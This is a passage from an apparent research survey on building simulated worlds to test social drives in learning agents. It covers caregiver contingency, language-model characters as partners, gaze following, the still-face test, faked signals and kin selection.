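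Counting responses isn't enough to measure contingency. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023), the designers set the chance that a caregiver would respond to an infant's pointing at anything from 1% to 99%. That is a sensible thing to vary, but a caregiver that acts all the time will also seem to respond often. A better measure subtracts what the caregiver would have done anyway:

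contingency = P(response | signal) − P(response | no signal)

Suppose one caregiver speaks within three seconds of 80% of the learner's cries, but also speaks in 75% of the three-second periods without a cry. Its contingency is 0.05. Another speaks after 40% of cries and in 2% of the other periods, so its contingency is 0.38. The first would score higher on LENA's count of conversational turns, although its speech depends very little on whether the learner cries. If several learners share a caregiver, the experimenter should calculate contingency separately for each learner, since the caregiver may respond to one and ignore the rest.

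The caregiver's replies also have to be relevant to what the child said. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) scores this automatically by using a language model to turn the child's utterance and the caregiver's reply into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. A caregiver that just repeated the child's words would score very well, so a person should also read a sample of the replies.

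Delay matters to an artificial learner partly because of the discount factor, γ. At ten steps a second with γ = 0.99, comfort keeps 74% of its value if it arrives after three seconds and 5% if it arrives after thirty. A caregiver that is prompt by human standards may therefore be too slow to teach this learner that crying brings comfort.

An experimenter can test whether contingency affects the result by recording everything a responsive caregiver does for one learner and replaying it to a second. Both get the same speech and touch at the same times, but only the first learner's behaviour affects what the caregiver does. Meals should stay responsive for both, or the second learner may starve. If the second becomes just as attached to its caregiver as the first, contingent comfort wasn't necessary for attachment in that world.

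## Using language models as simulated people

A language model could play a caregiver, a playmate or a neighbour. Like a human operator, it can respond to situations that nobody scripted, but it doesn't get tired or bored. By itself, it is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. It retains no information from one request to the next, so a caregiver consisting of the model alone would treat every meeting with the learner as the first. To make a character the learner can know for years, a designer has to put other software around the model.

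### From text prediction to a lasting character

Most later designs resemble that of Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by an early ChatGPT model. Each character starts with a persona, a paragraph giving its name, job, temperament and relationships. The software then keeps a memory stream, a dated list in plain English of everything the character does or notices. The list soon grows too long to show the model in full, so the software retrieves the memories with the highest scores:

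score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of simulated time since the character last used the memory. The model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10 (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking someone on a date). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the present situation. The software rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

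Suppose a caregiver finds the learner crying by a river. A month-old memory of the learner nearly drowning there might score 0.03 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.83, and a memory of sweeping the floor this morning 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The caregiver would recall the accident, as it should. But it might never recall a month of small kindnesses, which are a large part of any relationship, because each has a low importance rating.

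Reflection partly solves this. It starts when the importance ratings of recent memories add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in the town. The model generates questions that the latest 100 memories could answer. The software then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, which are added to the memory stream. For example, a caregiver might conclude that the child calms down faster when held.

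The model also plans each character's day in five to eight blocks, then divides these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, one character would have eaten lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. When a character notices something new, the model chooses whether to continue the plan or react.

The last layer turns text into actions. The town's software describes the available places to the model, which picks a building, then a room, then an object. Path-finding code walks the character there. The model also sets the object's new state, for example changing a coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". Letting the model set these states is too lenient for a world with bodily needs, because a caregiver could feed the learner food that doesn't exist.

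### Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a free software library from Google DeepMind that separates what a character attempts from what happens. A character describes what it wants to do. A Game Master, borrowed from tabletop role-playing games, then works out the result and tells each character what it could have observed. The Game Master also uses a language model. It tracks quantities such as money, and can refuse a payment that a character can't afford.

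Each character is a set of components, which might cover its plans, finances or health. The software combines the text from these components and prompts the model for the character's next action. Components can also use ordinary code, such as a hunger component that counts calories and outputs the result in words. A designer could therefore keep the homeostatic needs described earlier as exact numbers and translate them into words only for the language-model partners.

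Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, rebuilt the library so that the Game Master is made of interchangeable components too. A designer can let it generate events freely, restrict it to fixed rules, or do something in between. Characters can act in turn, all at once, or at independent times. The last option suits a world where the learner moves ten times a second and its partners speak every half-minute. Fixed rules should decide every physical outcome in a test of a social drive.

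In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), Concordia characters choose their actions by answering multiple-choice questions. This would make them easier to connect to a gridworld, since the designer could offer a caregiver character exactly the actions the world supports, such as feeding, holding, speaking and walking away.

### Partners for a learner that starts from nothing

Most published simulations of this kind contain only language-model characters. For example, *Investigating Moral Evolution via LLM-based Agent Simulation* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates bands of hunter-gatherers who hunt, share, rob and have offspring. Such societies can't show how a candidate drive develops, because every member has absorbed a great deal of human culture before the simulation starts. The characters usually don't learn from reward either, so the designer can only write an innate drive into the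 persona, where it is just an instruction to act kindly.

To test a drive, the learner must start from nothing and the language models must serve only as its partners. The closest experiments come from research on training small language models on about as many words as a child hears. In *Once Upon a Time*, Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model write stories, and a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, scored them from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model's reward combined these scores with a bonus for length. The model wrote 331,200 stories but received only about a million words of input during this stage.

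With feedback, a learner that had first read 90 million words outscored one that had read 500 million words and received no feedback, so the feedback made up for about 410 million words of reading. But a learner that had read only 20 million words still scored almost zero after feedback, although its stories had become longer. The length bonus alone could supply up to 29% of the maximum reward, before a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Martins and colleagues estimate that a child hears between 100 million and a billion words by age 13, so a child would hear 20 million words in three months to two and a half years.

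*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) comes closer to starting from nothing. Its learner began with random settings and alternated between ordinary practice at predicting text and a summarising game that rewarded it for communicating successfully. In four runs, the reward never rose and the learner's output degenerated into nonsense.

The kind of feedback also matters. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) had a small model converse with a larger teacher model. The small model improved little when it learned only from the teacher's example replies, but it improved noticeably when it learned which replies were preferable. According to the paper, more controlled experiments are needed.

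The results of BabyLM, an annual competition in this field, are discouraging so far. In one example method from *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), a learner completed unfinished passages over 20 rounds, and a teacher corrected it each time. Martins and colleagues found that this method did slightly worse than plain reading on several language tests. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry in the interaction track beat the models in the text-only track. The organisers have since merged the tracks, but entrants may still use an outside model to play a caregiver or peer.

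All these experiments measured language. The learners had no bodies or needs, and nobody tested whether they came to care about the teacher. Still, the experiments suggest that a newborn learner will get little from a partner's sentences. A first simulation should let the language model choose the caregiver's physical actions and a few fixed sounds, and introduce conversation once the learner can use it.

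### How much the characters resemble people

The best evidence that simulated characters resemble people comes from comparing them with the specific people they represent. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The characters matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. That is impressive, but answering a survey is very different from comforting a child every day for years.

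The 2023 town had a weaker test. A hundred people watched replays and ranked interview answers by how believable they were. The full design came first, and answers by paid human writers came fourth of five, ahead only of a version without memory, reflection or planning. Park and colleagues point out that the writers were not experts. A believable answer may also be one that no real person in that position would give. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed language-model simulations of society and criticised the field for often relying on judgements of believability.

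Even a match with real experiments can be hard to interpret. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce three classic studies in Concordia. In one, people do a tedious task, accept a small payment to tell the next participant it was fun, and then come to like it more. A plain language model showed no change of attitude in any condition. Characters with extra reasoning steps based on psychological theories did change their attitudes, but only after a lot of manual adjustment. One problem was that starting every character in the same café upset some of them before the experiment began.

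Matyas and colleagues regard the adjustment as a useful part of the method because it reveals conditions that the theories left unstated. But it is limited evidence of resemblance, because the team knew which result to aim for. The model may also have learned that result in training. Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that language models have been trained on countless papers about games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that a model playing a member of some group may reproduce a stereotype. Partners that run on the same model may also differ less than their personas suggest.

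Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, make a more general objection that predates the current models. They compare a simulated person to a digital picture of a pocket watch that copies how the hands move. The picture won't stop when nobody winds it, because it has no spring. They conclude that similar behaviour isn't enough to justify generalising from virtual people to real ones, whose bodies, histories and cultures are so different.

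A language model's lack of a human mind matters less when it serves as a partner than when it is the subject of an experiment, because the learner only encounters the partner's behaviour. A simulated caregiver can provide human-like care without a human mind. But its imitation of human behaviour is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, and a curious learner will create many of them. For example, the learner may bring its caregiver forty stones or scream every time someone opens a door.

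The characters can also be too agreeable. Park and colleagues found this in their town and suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests politely. Isabella, a café owner planning a party, rarely rejected suggestions, and over time she adopted other characters' interests. This happened within two simulated days, while an 18-year childhood has about 6,570. An experimenter could detect such drift by copying each partner once a simulated month and giving the copy the same interview and few test scenes each time. Using a copy keeps the interview out of the partner's memory.

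A related weakness appeared in a 2024 contest in which 25 teams wrote software around the same small model, Gemma 2, to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 out of 1. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. A partner that doesn't object when the learner grabs its food would mislead the learner about how people react. Far stronger models are now available, so a designer should test the chosen model directly for these weaknesses.

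### The cost of eleven million replies

A childhood has 92,000 waking hours, or about 11 million half-minutes. If one partner replied every half-minute, and each reply used 2,000 tokens (word fragments), including the persona and memories that the model has to read, the total would be 22 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost about $44,000 per learner. An experiment with 20 learners that have the drive and 20 that don't would cost nearly $1.8 million, even without reflection or planning.

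Speed is a bigger obstacle, as it is with human caregivers. At 1,000 times human speed, the childhood would take 92 hours, but each reply would have to arrive within 30 milliseconds. If each reply took one second, the learner would spend 128 days waiting.

The simplest remedy is to use rules for routine care and call the language model only in situations the rules don't cover. If one reply in 20 needed the model, the cost would fall to about $2,200 per learner and the waiting time to just over six days. A designer can also store several replies to each common situation and pick one at random. Stored replies can't refer to what happened yesterday, so they suit a passing neighbour better than a caregiver.

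Another option is distillation, in which a small, fast network learns to imitate a large one. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes a method for agents with up to 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A large model attempts a task, and the small agent learns to copy its responses from the successful attempts, then improves through reinforcement learning. A designer could make a caregiver this way, but would first have to define a successful episode of care. Selecting only episodes where the child stopped crying, for example, might produce an overprotective caregiver.

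When the learner needs only a reaction to its speech, a substitute that takes even less compute may be enough. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* trained models on transcripts of real families to predict how favourably a caregiver would respond to a child's utterance. The prediction is a single number, which serves as the learner's reward. This reward reflects what real parents do, but it doesn't give the learner a social partner.

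### Kindness that comes from the partners

Using language models as partners makes a learner's social drives harder to test, because companies have usually trained the models to be helpful and polite. A learner that grows up among them may become kind because its partners are, and the experimenter may mistakenly attribute that kindness to an innate drive.

This could happen in several ways. Partners that return every favour make sharing benefit the learner even without the drive (a payoff confound). A learner that imitates its partners will copy their helpfulness too. If a language model also decides what happens in the world, it may let generous acts succeed more often than selfish ones, as they do in many stories. Using the method of *ZeroHero* on the learner itself would train it to copy a polite model from the start.

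The control is to raise separate groups of learners among hostile, indifferent and kind partners, with the drive switched on in only half of each group. All the learners then meet the same unfamiliar partners, who need help and can't repay it. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Partners during childhood | Learners that help, drive off | Learners that help, drive on | Difference |
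|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Indifferent | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Kind | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Most of the learners who help in the bottom right-hand condition would have helped without the drive. An experimenter who ran only that condition would see 60% of learners helping and might overestimate the drive's effect. In this example, the effect is clearest among indifferent partners. If the drive made a difference only among kind partners, that would also be interesting, and would fit Byrnes's formula.

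Hostile caregivers would complicate the comparison, because the learner would lack care as well as kindness. It is better to give every group the same rule-based caregivers and vary only the neighbours and playmates. With 20 learners in each of the six groups, one language-model partner per learner would cost about $5.3 million at the full rate, or $265,000 if rules handled 19 of every 20 replies.

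The experimenter must also check that the hostile partners are hostile, since a polite model may slip out of the role. Zhou and colleagues gave their characters one of four dispositions, from selfish to universally caring, and had a separate classifier guess the disposition from behaviour alone. It identified each type with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, and the selfish characters robbed and fought much more than the others. So a language model can play a recognisably unkind character, at least in that world. But telling the types apart doesn't show how hostile a character is, because even mildly rude partners would differ from very kind ones. Counting how often each partner helps, refuses and harms the learner would measure the difference.

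## Adding gaze, facial expression and tone of voice

The easiest way to show a learner how its partners feel is to add a label such as "partner is sad" to its observations and have the social drive respond to the label. But if Byrnes is right about how social drives work, this skips the step that most needs testing.

### From crude detectors to caring about someone

Byrnes describes that step in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He thinks the hard-wired part of the brain contains simple detectors for faces, human gait, voices, touch and eye contact. They respond to rough patterns of shape and movement, so they make mistakes. When one fires, it triggers a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

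A predictor, one of the Thought Assessors described earlier, has to connect this signal to a concept the child has learned, such as that of a particular caregiver. Whenever the caregiver's face sets off a detector, the predictor learns to associate the signal with whatever the child is thinking about. Eventually, the thought of the caregiver triggers the signal even when she is in another room. The detector also has to pull the child's attention to the caregiver. Otherwise, a child who was thinking about berries when the caregiver walked in might come to associate the signal with berries.

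Other predictors learn to recognise feelings such as distress, and they learn only while the child is attending to its own body. Byrnes suggests that when the conspecific signal comes on, the child stops attending to its body for a fraction of a second. The child associates any feeling the predictors detect in that moment with the other person. An innate circuit can then make a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's displeasure unpleasant, and do the reverse for an enemy.

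Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the first kind of predictor, but much less confident about the circuit for compassion and spite. The origin of infants' interest in faces is also unsettled. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) reviews two explanations, an inborn face template below the cortex and an early sensitivity of the visual cortex to simple shapes. It proposes a third, that infants look at faces because they enjoy interacting with someone who responds to them. If that is the main reason, a designer could build in a reward for responsive interaction and let the learner develop an interest in faces from it.

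If the learner receives a "partner is sad" label, the drive works even if the learner has no concept of its partner. The drive can't attach to the wrong thing, and it doesn't have to generalize from a crying face to news of someone's accident. A good result therefore shows only what the drive would do if the learner had already solved the grounding problem.

The label also makes it impossible to test Byrnes's prediction about the balance between compassion and the wish to be liked. He thinks the same circuit produces both. Someone who makes eye contact or says hello is usually thinking about the child, so the circuit rewards the child for being liked. When the circuit fires at the sight of someone busy with something else, it rewards the child for that person's welfare in general. The balance should therefore depend on which situation sets off the circuit more often.

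An experimenter could test this by giving two groups of learners the same drive but different detectors. The first group's detectors would respond only to partners facing the learner, while the second group's would also respond to partners looking elsewhere. Each learner would later get a chance to help someone who would never find out who had helped. If Byrnes is right, the second group should help more often.

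### Four kinds of signal

The options are in rough order, from a label to a face and voice. The sizes in the table assume ten steps a second, a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and sound sampled 16,000 times a second.

| Signal | What the learner receives at each step | What it can test | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic flag | One number | What the drive does once the partner's state is known | Almost nothing |
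| Noisy expression vector | A few numbers that vary with the partner's state, plus random error | Whether the learner can infer feelings from outward signs | A small extra network |
| Rendered face and eyes | 12,288 numbers | Whether crude detectors find faces, and whether the drive attaches to the right concept | An image-processing network and a graphics card |
| Synthesised voice | 1,600 numbers | Whether tone conveys feeling before the learner understands words, or when it can't see the speaker | A sound-processing network and a large supply of speech |

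Yoshida and Man's agents inferred hunger from an expression vector like this one, but without the noise. Their runs in the row of squares took a million steps. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained agents on pictures of simple games for 3 to 30 million steps, using Nvidia V100 graphics cards. A childhood of 3.3 billion steps is over 100 times as long as the longest of these runs.

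If software drew 1,000 faces a second, it would need 38 days to draw one for every step of a childhood. Infants have a face in view between about 8% and 25% of the time, so drawing faces only when they are in view would cut this to between three and ten days. Drawing the faces in advance would take even less computation. Ten expressions at five intensities, seen from 24 angles, make 1,200 pictures per caregiver, and the simulation can look up the one it needs. The learner's network still has to process each picture, which takes much more computation than processing a vector.

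A caregiver who spoke for a tenth of the learner's waking hours would need about 9,200 hours of audio, but here too a designer could reuse a few thousand recordings in different tones. If only the tone matters, three numbers, for pitch, loudness and speed, may be enough.

Even a flag can support a modest test of grounding if it comes on only when the partner is close and in view. The experimenter can switch the flag off after childhood and give the learner indirect evidence of a partner's trouble, such as an empty food bowl. If the learner still goes to help, its drive is now attached to something it learned. A learner whose flag always showed the partner's true state would not have needed to learn this. Moving to faces makes sense once a drive has passed this test.

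### Learning to follow a gaze

Infants generally begin to follow an adult's gaze during their first year. In *Gaze following*, Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) tried to show that this needs no special inborn ability. They suggested that infants learn to look where the caregiver looks because they tend to find something interesting there.

The simulated infant sits facing a caregiver, surrounded by ten regions, one of which contains an interesting object. The object moves every second or two. The caregiver then looks at its new location with 75% probability, and otherwise looks somewhere else at random. The infant gets a reward of 1 for looking at the caregiver or the object and 0 for looking at an empty region, but the reward fades the longer the infant looks at the same thing. The infant can see which way the caregiver's head is turned only while looking at the caregiver.

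The infant first learned to keep looking back at the caregiver, and then gradually learned to follow the caregiver's gaze. In a test after 100,000 steps, or about seven hours of simulated time, how often it followed the gaze depended on the rewards. When looking at the caregiver's face gave a reward of −1, the infant spent only 1% of its time looking at the face, so it hardly ever followed the gaze, even though it had slowly learned where a turned head pointed. When the face gave a reward of 5 and the object 0.5, the infant spent half its time looking at the face and had little incentive to choose where it looked in between. Giving a learner a very strong preference for faces might therefore delay gaze following.

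Gaze following also failed to develop when the caregiver looked at the object only 25% of the time. The cue was apparently too weak to learn from, even though, by a simple calculation, an infant that followed this caregiver's gaze would have found the object on about 27% of tries, compared with 10% for looking at random.

Triesch and colleagues point out that an unreliable caregiver has the same effect as an infant that can't tell which way a head is turned. A blurry face could therefore ruin an experiment that would have worked with a simple arrow. Before starting, a designer can train an ordinary image classifier to read head direction from the rendered faces. If it does badly, the learner probably will too. A delay of one to three steps of a quarter second each before each gaze shift also slowed the learning or prevented it.

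Eye movements can be added later, since infants at first rely mainly on the direction of the head and don't reliably follow eye movements alone until about 18 months. A three-dimensional world raises a further problem, because several objects may lie along the line in which the head is pointing. *Learning gaze following in space* (Lau and Triesch, 2004) extended the model so that the simulated infant uses depth perception to work out which position the caregiver is looking at.

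The caregiver in the 2006 model never responds to the infant, and the infant is rewarded for following the caregiver's gaze because it leads to interesting objects. Gaze following is therefore not evidence that a learner cares about the other person, or even knows that the other person can see.

### Rewarding joint attention

Another approach is to reward agents directly for attending to the same things. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, gave each agent a network that produces an attention map, showing how much weight the agent puts on each square of the world. Each agent then learned from

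reward = the game's reward − β × (the mismatch between the agents' maps)

where β sets the strength of the incentive. The mismatch between two agents is 0 if their maps are identical and greatest if the maps don't overlap at all. Because early attention is mostly noise, training began with β at 0 and raised it gradually.

In one game, an agent could collect berries worth 1 or join a partner in catching a stag worth 5 to each of them. Only the agents with the joint-attention reward learned to catch stags. The reward made no difference in a game of collecting coloured coins, where agents could do well by attending to whatever was near them. In another test, the reward helped beginners learn a six-stage task faster from an expert in the same world, which is closer to what a child gains from a caregiver.

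Lee and colleagues tested agents with their training partners. Benintendi and colleagues tried the same reward in a game where two agents must choose the same one of five cards. The agents have seven steps in which to point at cards before each chooses privately. Agents with Lee's reward always matched their training partners, but did no better than chance with a stranger. Each pair had developed its own convention, such as always choosing the green card.

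Benintendi and colleagues' own method has three parts. It shuffles the colours and positions separately for each agent during training, so that "always choose green" stops working. It shows each agent where its partner was attending one step earlier. It also trains each agent to attend to objects its partner is about to attend to, instead of arbitrary spots on the screen. The agents matched familiar partners 87% of the time and strangers 82%. Removing any one part reduced matching with strangers to chance.

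A joint-attention drive therefore needs the same partner-swapping test as a learned caregiver. Shared objects also have to matter in the world, or the learner may satisfy the drive by looking at a blank wall with its caregiver. In both studies, the software read the agents' attention directly from their networks. A learner with a human-like upbringing would have to infer its partner's attention from head, eye and hand movements, as Triesch's infant did. As with JaxMARL's shared goals, success in these games doesn't show that an agent cares about its partner.

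### The still-face experiment

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Edward Tronick devised a simple test of whether infants expect people to respond to them. A mother plays with her baby face to face for a few minutes, then keeps looking at the baby with a blank, motionless face, then starts playing again. During the blank phase, babies typically try to get her to respond with smiles, sounds and gestures, then look away and become upset. Many are still fussy after she resumes playing.

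This is easy to run on a simulated pair. At ten steps a second, three phases of two minutes take 3,600 steps. In the middle phase, the caregiver stays in place, facing the learner, but its expression doesn't change and it doesn't speak, touch or react. As in the separation tests, the learner should be fed and warm beforehand. The experimenter records how often the learner looks at the caregiver, calls or reaches out, as well as its internal level of distress. Running the test on a copy of the learner prevents it from affecting the original's development.

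If smiles are innately rewarding, a blank face could distress even a learner that didn't expect a response, because it removes a source of reward. A second copy of the learner should therefore face a replay of the caregiver's earlier smiles and sounds, as in the test of contingency. If the learner is upset by the blank face but content with the replay, it was probably missing the smiles. If it tries to re-engage the caregiver in both cases, it was probably missing the responses.

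The experimenter can also examine the learner's prediction errors. Many reinforcement learning agents continually predict their future reward, and the prediction error is the difference between what happens and what the agent predicted. Suppose a smile worth 1 has followed 80% of the learner's calls. If the learner has come to expect this, its prediction error will be about −0.8 when a call goes unanswered. A learner whose caregiver smiled just as often, but at random, should show no such drop after its calls.

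The first few unanswered calls are the most informative because a continual learner will soon stop expecting a response. If each unanswered call reduced the learner's expectation by a tenth of its current value, it would fall from 0.8 to about 0.1 after 20 calls. Learners raised by an unresponsive caregiver make a useful comparison group, since they should expect little response from the start.

### Honest and faked signals

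Yoshida and Man's agents all express hunger by a fixed formula, so none can hide or fake it. Triesch's caregiver sometimes looks the wrong way, but only at random, and it gains nothing by misleading the infant. Human signals are less dependable. People can't easily blush on purpose, but they can smile when they are miserable, and children learn to cry for effect.

A signal can stay fairly honest without a fixed formula if sending it takes effort. In the earlier example of homeostatic reward, a meal was worth 9 to an agent with an energy level of −0.5 and 3 to one at −0.2. If crying reliably brings a meal but takes effort worth 5, it benefits only agents below −0.3, so a caregiver that hears a cry can infer real hunger. If crying takes no effort, it benefits any agent below −0.05, and the caregiver can infer very little about how hungry the agent is.

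A designer can also control directly how far partners can fake:

displayed state = (1 − k) × true state + k × chosen state

With k at 0, every signal is honest, and with k at 1, partners can display whatever they like. At k = 0.5, a partner with an energy level of −0.2 that pretends to be at −1 appears to be at −0.6. A partner at −0.8 that does the same appears to be at −0.9. Both exaggerate, but the learner can still tell which is hungrier. A sensible plan is to keep k at 0 in infancy, while the learner is finding out what expressions mean, and raise it later.

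A world with only honest signals can't show whether a drive leaves the learner open to exploitation. Suppose a well-fed partner at 0 pretends to be at −0.5, and the learner's coupling weight is 0.5. Feeding the partner seems to be worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to the learner. A learner at −0.2 would gain only 3 by eating the meal itself, so it will give its food away. If the partner then pretends to feel better, the learner's reward will register a success. The learner can never detect the deception from its reward alone, so the world must contain other evidence, such as the partner's hidden store of food.

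Honest signals also make it impossible to tell whether the learner cares about its partner's welfare or only about its partner's expression, because the way to make a hungry partner look content is to feed it. To test which it is, the designer can add a mask that shows a smiling face, or a drug that stops the partner from crying but leaves it hungry. The learner should first have a chance to find out what these do. If it then has one meal and one mask, and keeps the meal while putting the mask on its starving partner, the drive has taught it to care about its partner's expression rather than its welfare.

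## Adding kinship, lineage and inheritance

In the worlds described so far, partners differ in what they need and how honestly they show it, but none is related to the learner. Relatives came last in the ranking of what to build first because many tests don't need them. They matter if the candidate drive favours relatives, or if the designer wants to evolve a drive by natural selection instead of writing it by hand.

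### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection seems to rule out costly help, because an animal that gives away its food leaves fewer young than one that keeps it. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton published an answer. A gene that makes animals help can still spread if the animals they help tend to carry it too. This happens when

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. Both b and c are measured in surviving offspring. In a species with two parents, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

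Suppose that sharing food leaves the helper with 2 fewer offspring and the recipient with 5 more. A gene for sharing with full siblings spreads, because relatedness times benefit (rb) is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 offspring lost. A gene for sharing with half-siblings does not spread, because rb is only 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. Biologists call the spread of helping through relatives kin selection.

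Hamilton's rule resembles wb > c, the condition for a coupled learner to help. But the rule describes which inherited traits become common over generations, while the coupling weight w describes what one agent finds rewarding during its life. A learner gets no reward when its nephew prospers unless something has built that reward in, so adding relatives to a world does not by itself give the learner a new reason to help them. A designer can write relatedness into the reward, or let agents reproduce and see which traits survive.

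### Writing relatedness into the reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a genotype, which is a list of numbers standing for genes. The similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their lists match, so 1111 and 1110 have an h of 3/4. When two agents interact, each learns from

inclusive reward = own payoff + h × partner's payoff

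This makes h a coupling weight that varies from partner to partner and applies to payoffs instead of needs.

The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains b. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because it keeps c. If b is 2, c is 1, and 1111 meets 1110, each agent that cooperates gives up 1 but gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 through its partner, so both do better by cooperating. In general, cooperation raises the inclusive reward when c/b is less than h, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r.

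In the main experiment, Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for every possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. At every step, each agent played against all the others and itself. It could tell its opponents apart but didn't know their genotypes or remember their past moves, so it learned a separate habit for each one. Agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose h was above c/b and to defect against the rest. With c/b at 0.4, for example, an agent should cooperate with the 42 agents, including itself, that match it in at least three genes. Without the inclusive reward, everyone defected.

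This result was almost guaranteed, because the agents optimized only for their immediate reward, and cooperating changes that reward by hb − c. The experiment confirms that simple learners can discover which of two actions gives more reward, but it provides little evidence about how concern for relatives might arise.

A designer who copies the formula should also check how it treats strangers. When each gene has two equally common variants, two genotypes picked at random match at half their positions on average, so an unrelated agent's payoff counts half as much as the learner's own. Biologists usually measure relatedness against the population average, which gives strangers an r of 0. The designer can do the same with

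r = (h − average h)/(1 − average h)

If the average h is 0.5, then 1111 and 1110 have an r of 0.5 instead of 0.75. If they cooperated in the game above, they would only break even.

Rosseau and colleagues also tested agents that can't recognise anyone and so have to treat all partners alike. They placed 64 agents in eight communities, each with its own genotype. Agents had nine neighbours on average. Agents with the inclusive reward cooperated more than agents without it, and they cooperated most when few links ran between communities.

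A short calculation shows why. If a link between two agents in different communities is a tenth as likely as a link within one, an agent has on average five neighbours with its own genotype and four with others. Its average h with them is 0.75, so cooperating is advantageous when b is more than about 1.3 times c. If all links are equally likely, the agent has on average one neighbour with its own genotype and eight with others. The average h falls to 0.49, and b must be more than about twice c. Biologists call the tendency to stay near one's birthplace limited dispersal, or population viscosity. It lets animals help relatives without recognizing them.

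Rosseau and colleagues propose moving their reward to Neural MMO, the large survival world described earlier, but report no results there. They expect the reward to produce relationships that fixed teams can't. For example, agent A might share 60% of its genes with both B and C, who share only 20% with each other. A would then gain by keeping the peace between two enemies.

Metta AI, a similar project linked to the research lab Softmax, is an open-source gridworld. Its README describes agents that gather resources, attack one another and share rewards according to kinship. The designer can give each pair of agents a random kinship score or divide the agents into teams or clans. Mate choice is still only planned. David Bloomin's talk *Metta Learning* presents reward sharing as a route to cooperative general intelligence, but the talk's abstract and the README state aims and report no findings.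 Softmax's home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, now advertises leagues of games for coding agents and doesn't mention kinship.

Random relatedness scores would also be a poor model of a family. If the software draws each score independently, the learner's two closest relatives may be unrelated to each other, and where an agent grew up will not predict its score. To model a family, the software needs a recorded pedigree from which it can calculate relatedness.

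Putting relatedness in the reward gives the learner an innate social drive, whatever the scoring method. As with the "partner is sad" label, the simulator supplies the information directly, in this case the partner's payoff and relatedness, so a test of this drive can't show whether a learner could work out who its relatives are.

### Letting parents evolve

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, gave their agents no reward at all. They started with 2,000 agents in a world of 100 by 100 squares where plants keep regrowing, and let the population rise to at most 2,500. A small neural network controls each agent. Nothing scores the agents or selects the best ones, and the world never resets. An agent's network spreads only if the agent lives long enough to reproduce under these rules:

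| Event | Effect on energy |
|---|---|
| Birth | Starts at 65 |
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Any action except staying idle | A further −1 |
| Eating a plant | +20, up to a maximum of 200 |
| Feeding an adjacent agent | Moves a plant's worth of energy (20) to that agent |
| Reproducing, which requires at least 85 | −30 |
| Falling below 0 | Death |

A newborn receives a copy of its parent's network with small random changes, and can't reproduce for its first 100 steps. Each agent sees the plants and other agents in a window of 11 by 11 squares around it. Two labels on each visible agent show whether it is an infant and whether it is the viewer's offspring.

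Feeding a child does nothing for the parent's own survival. But the child is almost a copy of the parent, so their relatedness, r, is close to 1, and by Hamilton's rule feeding should spread if it helps the child more than it harms the parent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues raised the benefit of feeding, b, by making infants more helpless. In some runs infants got less energy from each plant, in others their attempts to eat often failed, and in others their attempts to move often failed. Trial runs without feeding confirmed that these handicaps generally made infants less likely to reach adulthood.

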